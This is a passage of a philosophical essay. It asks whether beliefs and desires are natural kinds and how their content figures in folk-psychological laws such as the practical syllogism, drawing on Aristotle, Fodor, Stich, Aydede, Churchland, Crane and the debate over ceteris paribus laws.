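# Beliefs and goals as natural kinds, and the role of content in folk-psychological laws

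## Beliefs, desires, content and natural kinds

Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and similar states. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on belief, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is some in it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether beliefs and desires are real kinds of state that a science of the mind could use, or something closer to a convenient way of talking. The disagreement extends to machines, because people also say that chess programs and language models believe and want things.

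The explanation of Sydney's walk mentions two states, each with an attitude kind and a content. The attitude kind is the general type of state, such as believing, desiring, hoping, intending or doubting, regardless of what the state is about. The content is what the state is about, and English usually expresses it in a that-clause. Sydney believes *that there is beer in the fridge* and desires *that she have a beer*.

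The attitude and the content of a mental state can each change without the other. Suppose Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge. If the content changes and she believes that the beer is in the cellar, she goes downstairs. If she instead wants there to be beer in the fridge, the content is the same but the attitude is different, and she may well go to the shop. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each relates a thinker to a proposition, something that can be true or false. "The belief that P" means the attitude of believing together with one particular content, where "that P" stands for any that-clause.

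What follows also depends on the distinction between types and tokens. If Sydney's flatmate also thinks there is beer in the fridge, there are two token beliefs, one in each head, of the same type. Types can be narrower or wider. Both tokens belong to the narrow type *belief that there is beer in the fridge* and to the wide type *belief*, which includes every belief anyone has, such as the belief that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey.

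### From a piece of reasoning to a law

Behind the explanation of Sydney's walk stands a generalisation, which philosophers call the practical syllogism:

*If someone desires that P, and believes that doing A will bring about P, then, other things being equal, they will try to do A.*

P can stand for anything a person might want and A for anything they might do, but P must stand for the same thing in both clauses. Sydney's belief about the fridge doesn't quite have the right form. Strictly, she also needs to believe that walking to the fridge will get her a beer, a belief people leave out because it is too obvious to mention.

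The name goes back to Aristotle, in *De Motu Animalium, Chapter 7*, a short treatise on how animals move. In one of his examples, a creature wants to drink, perceives that this is drink, and drinks at once. In another, a man needs a covering and a coat is a covering, so he makes a coat, working back from the finished coat to what he must do first. Aristotle says the two premises "result in a conclusion which is an action", whereas ordinary reasoning from two premises ends in a further truth. One premise concerns what is good and the other what is possible. He also noticed that the mind skips an obvious premise, as Sydney's does, and added that the action follows so long as nothing compels or prevents the agent.

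The setting of Aristotle's practical syllogism suggests that it is more than a piece of logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) describes a general theory of what moves animals, meant to cover insects as well as people. On that theory, an animal perceives something pleasant, its body heats up in response, and the heat starts the chain of internal processes that moves the limbs. This heating is the bodily side of desire. So when Aristotle writes that the action follows "straightway", he means more than a relation between sentences. *Practical Syllogism in Context. De Motu 7 and Zoology* also argues that the necessity of the conclusion does not reduce to logical connections.

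The modern causal reading came out of a mid-twentieth-century dispute, which Sandis (2015) recounts in *One Fell Swoop*. Many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein held that the relation between a person's reasons and their action was logical, normative or a matter of interpretation, not causal. In a presidential address in December 1961, the philosopher of science Carl Hempel argued against them that explaining an action by the agent's reasons has the same general logical character as explaining anything else. In 1963 Donald Davidson defended what he called the "ancient" and commonsense position that giving someone's reasons is a way of giving causes.

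Showing that beliefs and desires cause actions does not show that psychological laws connect them. The philosopher Robert Murray recounts a once common objection to Davidson's side, that reasons cannot be causes because explanations of action cite no laws. Davidson held that reasons can be causes without psychological laws. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he thought there is no underlying mental reality whose laws anyone could study apart from interpreting people as rational. On this view, Sydney's wanting a beer can cause her walk even if no psychological law connects the two.

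Functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the state it is, made the generalisation function as a law. Some functionalists, including Jerry Fodor, took it to be an empirical law that psychology could discover and refine. Others took it to be a piece of common sense, or a truth about what the words "belief" and "desire" mean, and the Open Encyclopedia reports that this second group has tended to be more sceptical about a science of belief. The first reading is at issue here. It differs from Aristotle's syllogism, which was one creature's train of thought ending in one action, because the law generalises about all such creatures.

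### Functional role, and being true or false

A state's functional role is the pattern of its causes and effects among inputs, other states and behaviour. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role of belief into three sets of conditions. Input conditions specify what typically produces a belief; for example, seeing or hearing rain tends to produce the belief that it is raining. Output conditions specify how a belief affects action. It leads people to behave in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true, so someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. Internal conditions specify how a belief interacts with other states, chiefly that people reason *from* their beliefs. Someone who believes it is raining takes the rain as given when working out whether the match will go ahead.

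According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory similarly treats a desire for something as a disposition to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Janet can want a yellow mango even while she is asleep or unwilling to go shopping, because she still has the disposition. The definition includes belief because it would otherwise imply that a woman who stutters desires to stutter, since she is disposed to act in ways that produce stuttering.

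Belief and desire are each described partly in terms of the other. Functionalists can accept this because they aim to define the states together, by their places in one pattern. But the pattern as described so far specifies only what any belief does given its content, not what that content is. Predicting what someone will do requires a particular content, such as rain, beer or Trenton.

Content also makes a state semantically evaluable, which means that one can ask whether the world is as the state represents it, or as the state requires. Sydney's belief is true if there is beer in the fridge and false if her flatmate has drunk it. Her desire is satisfied if she gets a beer and unsatisfied if she doesn't. A headache is a mental state too, and it certainly has effects, but it makes no sense to ask whether a headache is true. (How much of a content depends on the thinker's surroundings, and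 how much on what is inside the thinker, is the dispute over broad and narrow content.)

A belief has both causal and semantic properties. Many philosophers hold that the two are closely tied, and that Sydney's belief makes her act *because* of what it is about. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, called this the dogma of the field. The claim is not trivial, since a state could have both content and effects without having those effects because of its content. For example, a soprano's high note may have a meaning in the aria and also break a glass, but its meaning plays no part in breaking the glass.

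### Three accounts of natural kinds

A natural kind is a grouping whose members share properties that support explanation and prediction. The entry on natural kinds in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts such kinds with round green things. Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green, but studying some of them teaches us nothing further about the others. A natural kind in this sense need not be found in nature; according to the entry, money might be one.

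The oldest relevant account of natural kinds holds that the members of a kind share a hidden essence. Gold is the standard example. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons, so something that resembles gold but has a different atomic number isn't gold. Kinds of this sort have sharp boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) points out that chlorine has 17 protons and argon 18, and that nothing lies between them. Jade is not a kind in this sense, since the name covers two distinct minerals.

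Biological species rarely work like that, and Richard Boyd built an account of kinds around them. For Boyd, a kind is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps restoring the cluster. In a species, the mechanism may be the exchange of genes within a population, or the pressure of the niche in which the animals live. An animal whose colouring no longer hides it from predators tends to leave fewer offspring, so the colouring stays fairly uniform. No single property has to be present in every member, and the kind's boundaries can be vague. The usual objection is that deciding when two mechanisms count as the same is partly a matter of convention. In response, Matthew Slater dropped the mechanism and required only that the cluster be stable enough to support inference.

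The remaining account comes from Fodor's *Special Sciences* (1974). A special science is any science other than basic physics, such as economics or psychology. On this account, roughly, a predicate *P* names a natural kind relative to a science if that science has laws, in its own vocabulary, of the form "*Px* → *αx*" or "*αx* → *Px*", meaning that whatever is *P* brings about something else, or something else brings about *P*. Many things are transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, but no science has a law about this, so being transported there is not a natural kind.

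Fodor's positive example was monetary exchange. Gresham's law holds, roughly, that people spend bad money and hoard good money. If the law is true, it applies to payments in wampum, in dollar bills and by cheque, which have almost nothing physical in common. Fodor accepted token physicalism, on which each payment is still a physical event, but he denied that the *types* of a special science must correspond to types in physics. He thought psychology was in the same position as economics, and that automata without neurons might satisfy its predicates. He also allowed that the laws of the special sciences typically have exceptions, and he acknowledged that his account is circular, since people who disagree about which groupings are kinds will disagree, for the same reasons, about which generalisations are laws.

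That account makes it easiest for beliefs to be kinds, which is a reason to treat it with caution. If the members of a group share only a role, it is not obvious why a discovery about some of them should hold for the rest. Millikan (1999), in *Historical kinds and the “special sciences”*, rejects Fodor's picture and doubts that a single empirical science could cover many different realisations of one functional property. Fodor would presumably reply that economics does, though the strength of that reply depends on how good the laws of economics are.

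The account of natural kinds a person adopts affects what they look for in the mind. Some philosophers look for a hidden nature behind desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Carolyn Morillo and Timothy Schroeder both treat desire as whatever natural kind is responsible for the effects people associate with wanting. Both point to the brain's dopamine-releasing reward system. Morillo takes its activity to be pleasure, while Schroeder takes its output to be a form of unconscious learning. On Schroeder's view, a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires, provided it could represent things and learn in the right way. Someone who defines desire by its effect on action would call that absurd. Someone looking for the underlying nature can reply that the nature of gold also turned out to be something other than being a yellow metal.

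### What it would take to vindicate belief and desire

Fodor returned to the subject in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987), with a test for whether a scientific psychology endorses beliefs and desires or replaces them. Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, quote his three conditions. The psychology has to posit states such that:

1. the states are semantically evaluable;
2. the states have causal powers;
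3. the implicit generalisations of everyday belief/desire psychology are largely true of them.

Each condition excludes something that the others would let in. Headaches are excluded because they are neither true nor false, although they have causal powers. A sentence in a diary that nobody will ever open is true or false, but it is excluded because it moves no one to act. An early stage of vision might contain states that represent the angle of an edge and cause further processing. These would meet the first two conditions but fail the third, because people don't weigh such states against their wants and act on them. The practical syllogism is the central generalisation that the third condition covers. The word "largely" allows for everyday psychology being wrong in places.

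Fodor offered the list as a stipulation, and Jones and colleagues accept it as one, though they say they aren't sure they have any intuitions about the essential properties of beliefs. They also ask why science should bear on whether beliefs exist. No respectable science mentions comfortable chairs or Picasso prints, yet nobody concludes that there are none. Their answer, on Fodor's behalf, is that beliefs and desires matter because of the causal explanations they appear in. People still call each other phlegmatic, long after giving up the theory that excess phlegm was the cause. The word "belief" could also stay in use after the theory behind it had turned out false, but Fodor would not have counted that as saving beliefs.

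Meeting the three conditions would still leave two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether *belief in general* is a natural kind, which requires that all the states people call beliefs, about beer, God or arithmetic, have enough in common to support explanation and prediction. The other is whether *the belief that P* is a kind, for some particular P. For example, is believing that there is beer in the fridge enough to put people in a group worth generalising about?

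Answering yes to one question does not commit us to answering yes to the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some philosophers deny that memory is a natural kind but allow that episodic memory (of events one lived through) and semantic memory (of facts) may each be one, and that one could take a similar position on emotion and fear. Belief could likewise be too broad to be a natural kind even if some narrower types of belief are not. In the other direction, a type can fall under a law without being the type that the law is about. Planets travel in ellipses because they have mass, which has little to do with their being planets. Sydney's belief falls under the practical syllogism. It might do so simply because it is a belief, in which case its being about beer matters no more to the law than being a planet matters to gravitation. Or the law might not be able to apply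 to her belief at all without its content.

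## How one law covers many beliefs in the case of a thirsty person

Sydney comes home one winter evening, thirsty. Nobody could use the practical syllogism to predict what she will do next without knowing what her beliefs and desires are about. Here is the law again, with a variable added for the person:

*For any person S, outcome P and action A: if S desires that P, and S believes that doing A will bring about P, then, other things being equal, S will try to do A.*

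S appears in the desire, the belief and the attempt because all three must belong to the same person. If Sydney wants water but only her flatmate knows how to work the tap, we can't use the law to predict what either of them will do. A appears in both the belief and the attempt, so the belief determines which action the person will try. P appears in the desire and also in the belief, as part of the longer content *that doing A will bring about P*.

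Other everyday generalisations explain why Sydney wants a drink. The philosopher Paul Churchland (1999), in *The Semantical Problem*, lists several, including that people who go without fluids for some time tend to feel thirst, and that people who feel thirst tend to desire something drinkable. To explain why she goes to the tap, we also need her belief about how to get water and the law that connects such a belief to her desire.

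### Twelve pairs and three actions

Suppose Sydney has three desires: that she have water, that the room be warmer, and that her sister know she is home. She also believes that turning on the tap will get her water, that closing the window will make the room warmer, that phoning her sister will let her sister know she is home, and that pulling the fire alarm will empty the building. Each of the three desires can pair with each of the four beliefs, which makes 12 pairs.

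| | Tap → she has water | Window → room is warmer | Phone → sister knows | Alarm → building empties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wants water** | turns on the tap | – | – | – |
| **Wants a warmer room** | – | closes the window | – | – |
| **Wants her sister to know** | – | – | phones | – |

The law applies to three of the twelve pairs, because in the other nine the contents of the belief and the desire don't fit together. For example, if Sydney wants water and believes that closing the window will warm the room, she has no reason from that pair to close the window. The belief about the fire alarm fits none of her desires, so she leaves the alarm alone, although she may be surer of that belief than of the other three.

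If we describe the same evening by attitude kinds alone, each of the twelve pairs consists of a desire and a belief about means, and nothing separates the three pairs that lead to action from the nine that don't. A law stated at this level might be that anyone who has a desire and a belief about means will try to do the action the belief is about. On that law, Sydney's thirst would make her pull the fire alarm. A weaker version, that she will try to do *something*, avoids this mistake but doesn't predict what she will do.

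More information of the same sort doesn't help much. Someone who knows that each of the three desires fits exactly one belief, and that no two fit the same one, is still left with 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible ways to match the desires to the four beliefs. If they know instead that one desire is much stronger than the others, they can predict that Sydney will act on that desire first, but not that she will do it by turning on the tap.

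One could instead write a separate law for each content, without variables, so that one law covered water and taps and another covered warmth and windows. These laws would make the right predictions, but the list would be endless, and nothing would explain why every entry had the same form. The law with variables covers all three of Sydney's actions and also a stranger who takes a train because he wants to be in Trenton. Applying it requires knowing whether the contents match, even though the law mentions no particular content.

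To find the three pairs, one needs to know that the desire and part of the belief have the same content, but not that this content concerns water. If somebody labelled the outcomes 1, 2 and 3, using the same labels in the desires and the beliefs, the labels would pick out the same three pairs. So something other than the content itself could mark sameness of content.

### The belief box

The computational account of the attitudes makes use of exactly this gap. Aydede (2000), in *On the Type/Token Relation of Mental Representations*, gives a formulation that he traces to Hartry Field and Fodor. Slightly simplified, it has two parts:

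1. For each attitude, there is one computational relation that belongs to that attitude and to no other.
2. A person has the attitude towards P if and only if they stand in that relation to some mental representation, #P#, and #P# means that P.

The hash marks stand for a sentence in an inner code, which philosophers call Mentalese or the language of thought. A computational relation is a way of storing and using such sentences, and the one that makes a sentence a belief is nicknamed the *belief box*. Sydney believes that the tap will give her water if a sentence with that meaning is in her belief box. A sentence is in the box if it has the functional role of a belief, so the box need not be a place in the brain. Her desires are sentences in a different box. The box a sentence is in therefore determines the kind of attitude, and the sentence's meaning determines the content.

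Here is how such a system could find the matching pairs:

1. The desire box contains #I have water#.
2. The belief box contains #if I turn on the tap, I have water#, along with the sentences about the window, the phone and the alarm.
3. A mechanism searches the belief box for an if-sentence whose second half has the same shape as the sentence in the desire box.
4. It finds one, and passes the first half, #I turn on the tap#, to whatever controls movement.

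This toy mechanism ignores conflicts between desires and the choice between several ways to satisfy one, but none of its steps requires access to what the sentences mean. Fodor (1980) generalized this into the formality condition, under which mental processes have access only to the formal properties of representations. The outcome still makes sense given what Sydney wants, provided that sentences with the same shape in her head also have the same meaning. A large part of the account's appeal is that digital computers routinely manipulate sentences by their form.

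To explain what would show that inner sentences were a person's beliefs, Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, imagines finding a tiny screen covered with English sentences inside somebody's head. If the screen displayed only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*, the sentences would hardly be that person's beliefs. They would have to match what the person believes, so that "there is an elephant in front of me" appears when an elephant comes into view and disappears when it leaves. They would also have to affect what the person thinks or does, because a screen could show matching sentences and still make no difference if it were removed. Stich suggests a test for this. If the screen displays "All Italians love pasta" and "Sven is an Italian", one can cover the sentence about Sven and see whether "Sven loves pasta" still appears. In Sydney's case, covering the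 sentence about the tap should leave her thirsty and standing in the kitchen, but she should still close the window and phone her sister.

If psychology found such sentences, it would have states that correspond to beliefs and desires type by type, which is why *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* describes the account as a potential scientific vindication of folk psychology. But the matching argument shows only that something must recur between the desire and the belief, not that the sentences exist. Gilbert Harman argued for a requirement of roughly this strength. On his view, a mental state that represents Paul as being in Pittsburgh must share one aspect with other states about Paul and a different aspect with states about other people being in Pittsburgh. Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, likewise holds that common sense treats beliefs as complex states with recurring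 parts. For example, a person's concept of water is part of both their belief that water is H₂O and their desire for a glass of water. He sees nothing in common sense that also makes these states sentences.

A person can also meet the requirement without storing a sentence for every belief. In *Computational Psychology*, Mellor (1984) describes his own belief that water flows only through open taps as a disposition to get from representations of flowing water to representations of an open tap. On this view, the belief about means still has to fit the desire, because a representation of flowing water triggers it.

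Another alternative is a map. In an example from Stalnaker's *Mental Content and Linguistic Form* (1990), Angus is in Edinburgh and wants to travel to London or Liverpool, whichever trip is shorter. He goes to Liverpool, and if anyone asks, he says that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. Suppose he keeps this information in a mental map, which he consults when he needs it, and stores no sentence like his answer. We would not conclude that he never believed Liverpool was closer. Stalnaker infers that ordinary talk of belief does not commit us to any view about the form in which people store information. That seems right, and it makes the belief box an empirical hypothesis about how people come to satisfy the practical syllogism. The law could be true of Angus and Sydney even if the hypothesis were false.

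### Sharing a belief

Sydney's flatmate is thirsty too, and he also turns on the tap. The natural explanation for both people is that they want water and believe that turning on the tap will provide it. This explanation is an instance of the law, with particular values for P and A, and it covers both people only if they share that desire and that belief. Aydede uses the term *publicity* for the requirement that different people, or one person at different times, can share an attitude. Without publicity, an instance of the law that was true of Sydney tonight could not be true of her flatmate, or even of Sydney tomorrow.

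The law with its variables left in would hold of both Sydney and her flatmate if each person's desire matched their own belief, even if the two people's beliefs and desires had no content in common. But then nobody could use the law to predict what the flatmate will do. To make a prediction, Sydney has to put in values for P and A that she understands, and the flatmate has to be able to want and believe those same things. Other generalisations depend on shared content more directly. One on Aydede's list is that thirsty people who believe they are thirsty tend to seek water, which is about people who share that particular belief.

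One suggestion is that a sentence in Sydney's head and a sentence in her flatmate's head are tokens of the same type because they have the same physical properties. Aydede thinks it extremely unlikely that two people who believe that snow is white do so because they have physically identical tokens in their brains. He assumes this without arguing for it, and he allows that a physical classification might work better for pain or for seeing red. The assumption is reasonable, since it would be surprising if people who learned about taps in different ways, at different ages and in different languages had all ended up with the same arrangement of neurons.

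Stich adds an argument that would hold even if brains were much more alike than they are. Suppose everyone has an inner screen that displays what look like English sentences. Otto, who speaks German, is unusual because the shape "it's raining" appears on his screen when it snows. He opens his umbrella when the shape "it's snowing" appears, but never when "it's raining" does. His screen also displays "Rain is white". To express the belief that goes with the shape "it's raining", he says "Es schneit", German for "it's snowing". Clearly, when the shape "it's raining" appears, Otto believes that it is snowing. So two people can have the same shape in their heads but different beliefs.

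We can say that Otto's code differs from everyone else's, and that the shape "rain" means snow in it, only if something makes that code the right one for him. If we could choose a new code for each person without restriction, any shape in anyone's head could count as any sentence we like. The obvious candidates for what makes a code the right one are the facts that revealed Otto's difference, such as what causes the sentence and what he does as a result.

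That suggests classifying inner sentences by their functional role. The practical syllogism doesn't help, because it applies to every P in the same way. Aydede makes this point about rules of logic, which can lead from any sentence to any other given suitable further premises, and so don't distinguish a sentence about water from one about warmth. The classification has to rely on more specific connections, which vary between people. In Aydede's example, you and I both infer that a bachelor is unmarried, but you also infer that he is neurotic. If every such connection counts, your word for bachelors and mine have different roles, and we share no beliefs about bachelors. But the connections that everybody makes are too few to give each concept its own role.

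Aydede concludes that no available account explains what it is to share a belief, although people's success in explaining one another's behavior suggests that there must be one. Classifying beliefs by what they refer to would make them easy to share, but it would also group together beliefs that should be kept distinct. For example, it would count Oedipus's belief that he married Jocasta as the belief that he married his mother, even though he did not know she was his mother.

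Perhaps publicity is too strong a requirement. Aydede mentions that some philosophers deny that explanation by laws requires strictly identical attitudes, and the case of the thirsty flatmate makes this plausible. He may think that tap water tastes of chlorine, while Sydney has never noticed, but this doesn't change the prediction that he will turn on the tap. His desire and belief have to match each other closely, since otherwise he may do nothing, but they can resemble Sydney's more loosely. The drawback is that "the belief that P" would then name a vaguer type than it seems to, and in borderline cases there would be no clear answer about whether two people believe the same thing.

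Stich's account of belief ascription suggests where the apparent precision comes from. When Sydney says that her flatmate believes the tap will give him water, she is comparing him with herself. She means, roughly, that he is in a belief state with the same content as the one that would underlie her words if she now sincerely said, "The tap will give him water." The account appeals to a hypothetical assertion because people can ascribe beliefs that nobody has ever expressed, such as Stich's example, the belief that Buckingham Palace is filled with pickles. On this account, Sydney uses a possible state of her own as a standard for describing her flatmate's, much as people once used the length of a foot as a standard for measuring.

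### Numbers and propositions

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, compares phrases such as "believes that p" to "numerical attitudes" such as "has a mass of n kilograms". Replacing *n* with a number, or *p* with a proposition, gives a description that is true of some things and false of others. The laws that use these phrases generalise over all the numbers or all the propositions. His examples include the law that an object of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f/m*, and his own version of the practical syllogism.

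A force of 10 newtons accelerates a 2-kilogram trolley at 5 metres per second squared and a 5-kilogram trolley at 2. Someone who knew only that a trolley had some mass and that some force was acting on it could not say how fast it would accelerate, just as someone who knew only that Sydney had some desires and some beliefs could not say what Sydney would do. Psychological laws therefore depend on content much as physical laws depend on the values of quantities such as mass and force. Churchland used this parallel to show that folk psychology is an empirical theory, but he also argued that the theory may well be false, so the parallel does not show that beliefs exist.

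Numbers are useful for describing mass because relations among numbers correspond to relations among objects. If one bag of sugar outweighs another on a balance, it gets the larger number. If two bags go on the pan together, the pair gets the sum of their numbers. Anyone can check these facts about the bags without mentioning numbers.

Churchland names entailment, equivalence and inconsistency as the relations between propositions that let one law cover many beliefs. In his sample laws, someone who fears that p desires that not-p, and someone who believes both that p and that if p then q will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. The practical syllogism needs even less, only that the desire and the belief share an outcome and that the belief's structure links this outcome to an action.

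None of this puts beliefs on a scale like the one for mass, where any two values are equal or one is greater. Entailment orders some propositions. For example, the proposition that there are no pandas in Tibet entails that there are none in northern Tibet, and is in that sense stronger. But most pairs of propositions, such as those Sydney believes about the tap and the window, can't be ordered this way, and there is no amount by which one exceeds the other. This difference doesn't rule out using propositions as labels for beliefs, since a system of labels can have a different structure from a numerical scale.

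A more troubling problem is that beliefs don't reliably follow the relations among propositions. When two bags go on the pan, their masses add, but people do not believe everything that their beliefs entail. Stich remarks that mathematics would be much less challenging if they did, and he suspects that each of us has at least one pair of contradictory beliefs. In standard logic a contradiction entails every proposition, so if he is right and belief followed entailment, each of us would believe everything. But people do reliably recognise the same content when it turns up again and draw short inferences, which is most of what the practical syllogism relies on.

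It is harder to say when two contents are the same than when two numbers are. Stalnaker defends a view on which propositions true in exactly the same possible circumstances have the same content. He acknowledges the difficulty that someone can apparently believe that seventeen is a prime number without believing that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to a straight angle, though both are true in all possible circumstances. The same difficulty arises when a law requires the contents of a belief and a desire to match. Suppose Sydney wants the dial on a safe to be at 169, and believes that pressing a red button will set it to the square of 13. The dial is at 169 in exactly the possible circumstances in which it is at the square of 13, so on Stalnaker's view the contents match and the law predicts that she will press the button, but she won't if she hasn't worked out that the square of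 13 is 169.

Contents that reflect the structure of sentences would distinguish "169" from "the square of 13". But they would also distinguish Angus's belief that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London from the belief that London is farther from Edinburgh than Liverpool is, and those look like the same belief worded differently. We can use a balance to decide which bags get the same number for mass, but philosophers can appeal only to what people say and do to decide which beliefs have the same content. Different cases support different ways of counting beliefs.

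### Is content part of the state?

We use the number one to describe the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar, but the bag doesn't weigh a kilogram because of a causal relation to that number. If propositions are like numbers, they may be only our means of describing Sydney's state, and not part of it.

This would remove a puzzle from Crane's (1990) *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions*. Propositions are abstract objects, with no location and no effects. If believing something is a relation to a proposition, it is hard to see how a belief could make Sydney's arm move. But temperature also looks like a relation to a number, as in "a temperature of 100 degrees", and temperatures have effects. They can because an object's temperature is a property of the object alone, one of a family of properties that we label with numbers for convenience. Perhaps beliefs are a family of properties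 that we label with propositions for the same reason. *The measure of mind* (Matthews, 1994) discusses an account of this kind, on which attitudes are not relations to propositions. Matthews has since combined it with the view that attitudes are dispositions. On the combined view, Sydney could believe that the tap will give her water without any inner sentence to that effect.

Crane thinks the analogy fails when we consider units. The same bag of sugar weighs 1 kilogram or 2.2 pounds, and neither number is the correct one. For beliefs, choosing a language is like choosing a unit. An English speaker describes Alf's belief with the sentence "Snow is white" and a French speaker with "La neige est blanche". But the proposition is supposed to be what these two sentences have in common, so changing the language doesn't replace it with another proposition. If Alf's belief had a different proposition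 as its content, it would be a different belief. Crane compares this with being someone's son. A son has one particular father, and who that father is can't depend on a choice of unit. He concludes that the proposition helps make a belief the belief it is, and that the puzzle about how beliefs can have effects remains.

Crane is right that content is not as arbitrary as the number on a set of scales, but this may not defeat the measurement view, because its defenders can compare propositions to masses and sentences to numbers. One kilogram and 2.2 pounds are about the same mass, and an object with a different mass would be in a different state, whatever unit we used. Similarly, a belief with different truth conditions would be a different belief, whatever sentence we used to describe it. Content would then be essential to the state, as Crane wants, but this alone would not make the state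 a relation to an abstract object.

Even on the measurement view, Sydney herself must be in a state that accounts for the match between her desire and her belief. We use numerals to record how much sugar is in a bag, but the difference between one kilogram and two is in the sugar itself. Likewise, something about Sydney must connect her desire for water with her belief about the tap rather than her belief about the window, or the law would work only by coincidence. It might be a repeated inner sentence, or a disposition of the kind Mellor describes. Calling content an index leaves this open without making content a fiction.

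The analogy with mass also doesn't explain how beliefs can be mistaken, since an object's mass never is. Sydney's belief about the tap is mistaken if the water company has turned off the supply, and whatever property the proposition picks out has to account for that. Stalnaker suggests that a state represents that P if, under normal conditions, the fact that P would cause the state and the state would not occur without it. On this view, misrepresentation occurs when conditions are not normal. If he is right, what Sydney's state represents depends partly on how such states are normally connected to her surroundings, whereas a bag has its mass by itself.

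The comparison with mass also bears on whether the belief that P, for some particular P, is a natural kind. Mechanics has laws about mass but no special law about things that weigh two kilograms. If belief is like mass, the practical syllogism is a law about belief and desire in general, and Sydney's belief that the tap will give her water is one value among many. The law would then depend on content, but not every content would define its own kind. Psychology does seem to have some generalisations about particular contents. Aydede's list includes, for example, the claim that people who believe something is a dog tend to believe it is an animal. But he finds that few of these look like laws, since most depend on what a particular group happens to think. People who believe something is a star usually believe it is a celestial object, but the ancient Greeks apparently took the stars to be holes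 in the celestial spheres, with cosmic fire showing through.

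## When the thirsty person does not drink, and whether the rule is still a law

Suppose Sydney wants water, believes that turning on the tap will get her some, and stays on the sofa. Her desire and her belief match, so the practical syllogism applies to her, but she doesn't do what it predicts. If the law allowed no exceptions, her case would refute it. Anyone who still calls it a law has to qualify it with "other things being equal", which philosophers often write in Latin as *ceteris paribus*.

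Rupert (2007), in *Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology*, lists some of the exceptions that "ceteris paribus" is meant to cover. Someone may want an outcome and believe that an action is the most efficient way to get it, but still not attempt the action. They may expect the action to have consequences they hate much more than they like the outcome. They may also think they can't do it, get distracted from the goal, or have a severe brain haemorrhage. Rupert adds that nobody can say precisely where the list ends.

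### Which exceptions psychology can describe

Perhaps Sydney's pipes bang, and she would rather stay thirsty than wake the baby next door. Or perhaps she has hurt her ankle and believes she can't stand up. These explanations involve only further desires and beliefs, so we can write them into the law. Horgan and Woodward (1985) do this in *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay*, adding that no other desire may override the one in question, and that the person must believe that the action is within their power and that no preferable means is available. They still keep "ceteris paribus" in the law, and they need it, because Sydney could meet all these conditions and still not drink because she became absorbed in a film.

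Distraction is psychological, but it isn't a belief or a desire, and we need terms such as attention and memory to describe it. Habit is similar. Amaya (2020), in *Out of habit*, discusses real-life cases in which people act habitually but contrary to their beliefs. Sydney might know that her flatmate moved the glasses last week and still open the old cupboard. Psychologists could add conditions about attention and habit to the law, but it would then no longer be about belief and desire alone.

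A stroke can keep Sydney on the sofa as surely as the belief that she can't stand, but it is neither a reason for staying there nor a lapse of attention. A doctor would explain what happened in terms of blood vessels and damaged tissue. Psychology has no words for these, and a catch-all such as "unless something physical stops her" would also cover sedatives, falling ceilings and an endless number of other things.

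The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) describes the resulting problem as a choice between falsity and triviality. The law is false without the hedge "other things being equal", but if the hedge means only "unless they don't", the law is true but empty. It would then be just as true that thirsty people stand on their heads, other things being equal.

An open-ended hedge can mean more than that. Lange, in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?*, uses the example of the eighteenth-century British navy, in which a man could be a commissioned officer only if he was an aristocrat, unless he was an aristocrat's protégé, or there was fraud, or he had shown special gallantry as a sailor, "or something like that". A reader knows roughly how to continue this list, just as anyone who understands the practical syllogism knows that Sydney's having a stroke counts as an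 exception and that its being Tuesday doesn't. But a meaningful sentence can still be false, so the hedged law also needs an account of what would make it true.

### Why the law matters to whether belief is a kind

On Fodor's account of natural kinds, belief is a kind because a science has laws about it. Without such laws, that reason for calling belief a kind disappears. Wallis (1994) points out in *Ceteris Paribus Laws and Psychological Explanations* that Fodor also used hedged laws in his theory of how mental representations get their content.

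Belief could still be a natural kind on other grounds. Boyd, for example, treats kinds as clusters of properties, which can tolerate exceptions. The dispute over laws therefore casts doubt on the easiest argument that belief is a kind, but not on the harder ones.

Jaegwon Kim argued that psychology could not have laws about kinds with many different physical realizations. Towl (2012), in *Laws and constrained kinds*, replies that Kim assumes findings about some members of a kind can extend to the rest only if an internal physical property defines the kind. Towl uses motor neuroscience to argue that this assumption is false.

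### Schiffer, Fodor and completers

Stephen Schiffer and Fodor debated hedged laws in the journal *Mind* in 1991. Schiffer denied that there are any true psychological laws, though he thought talk of beliefs and desires was useful. Fodor held that psychological laws can be true despite their hedges. Fischer Servi (2005), in *On the Schiffer-Fodor Controversy over Ceteris Paribus Psychological Laws*, reconstructs the debate around a definition that Schiffer tried out while granting Fodor's assumptions:

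*"Other things being equal, A leads to B" is true if, for every physical realizer R of A, there is a condition C, at the same level of description as R, such that R and C together are sufficient for B.*

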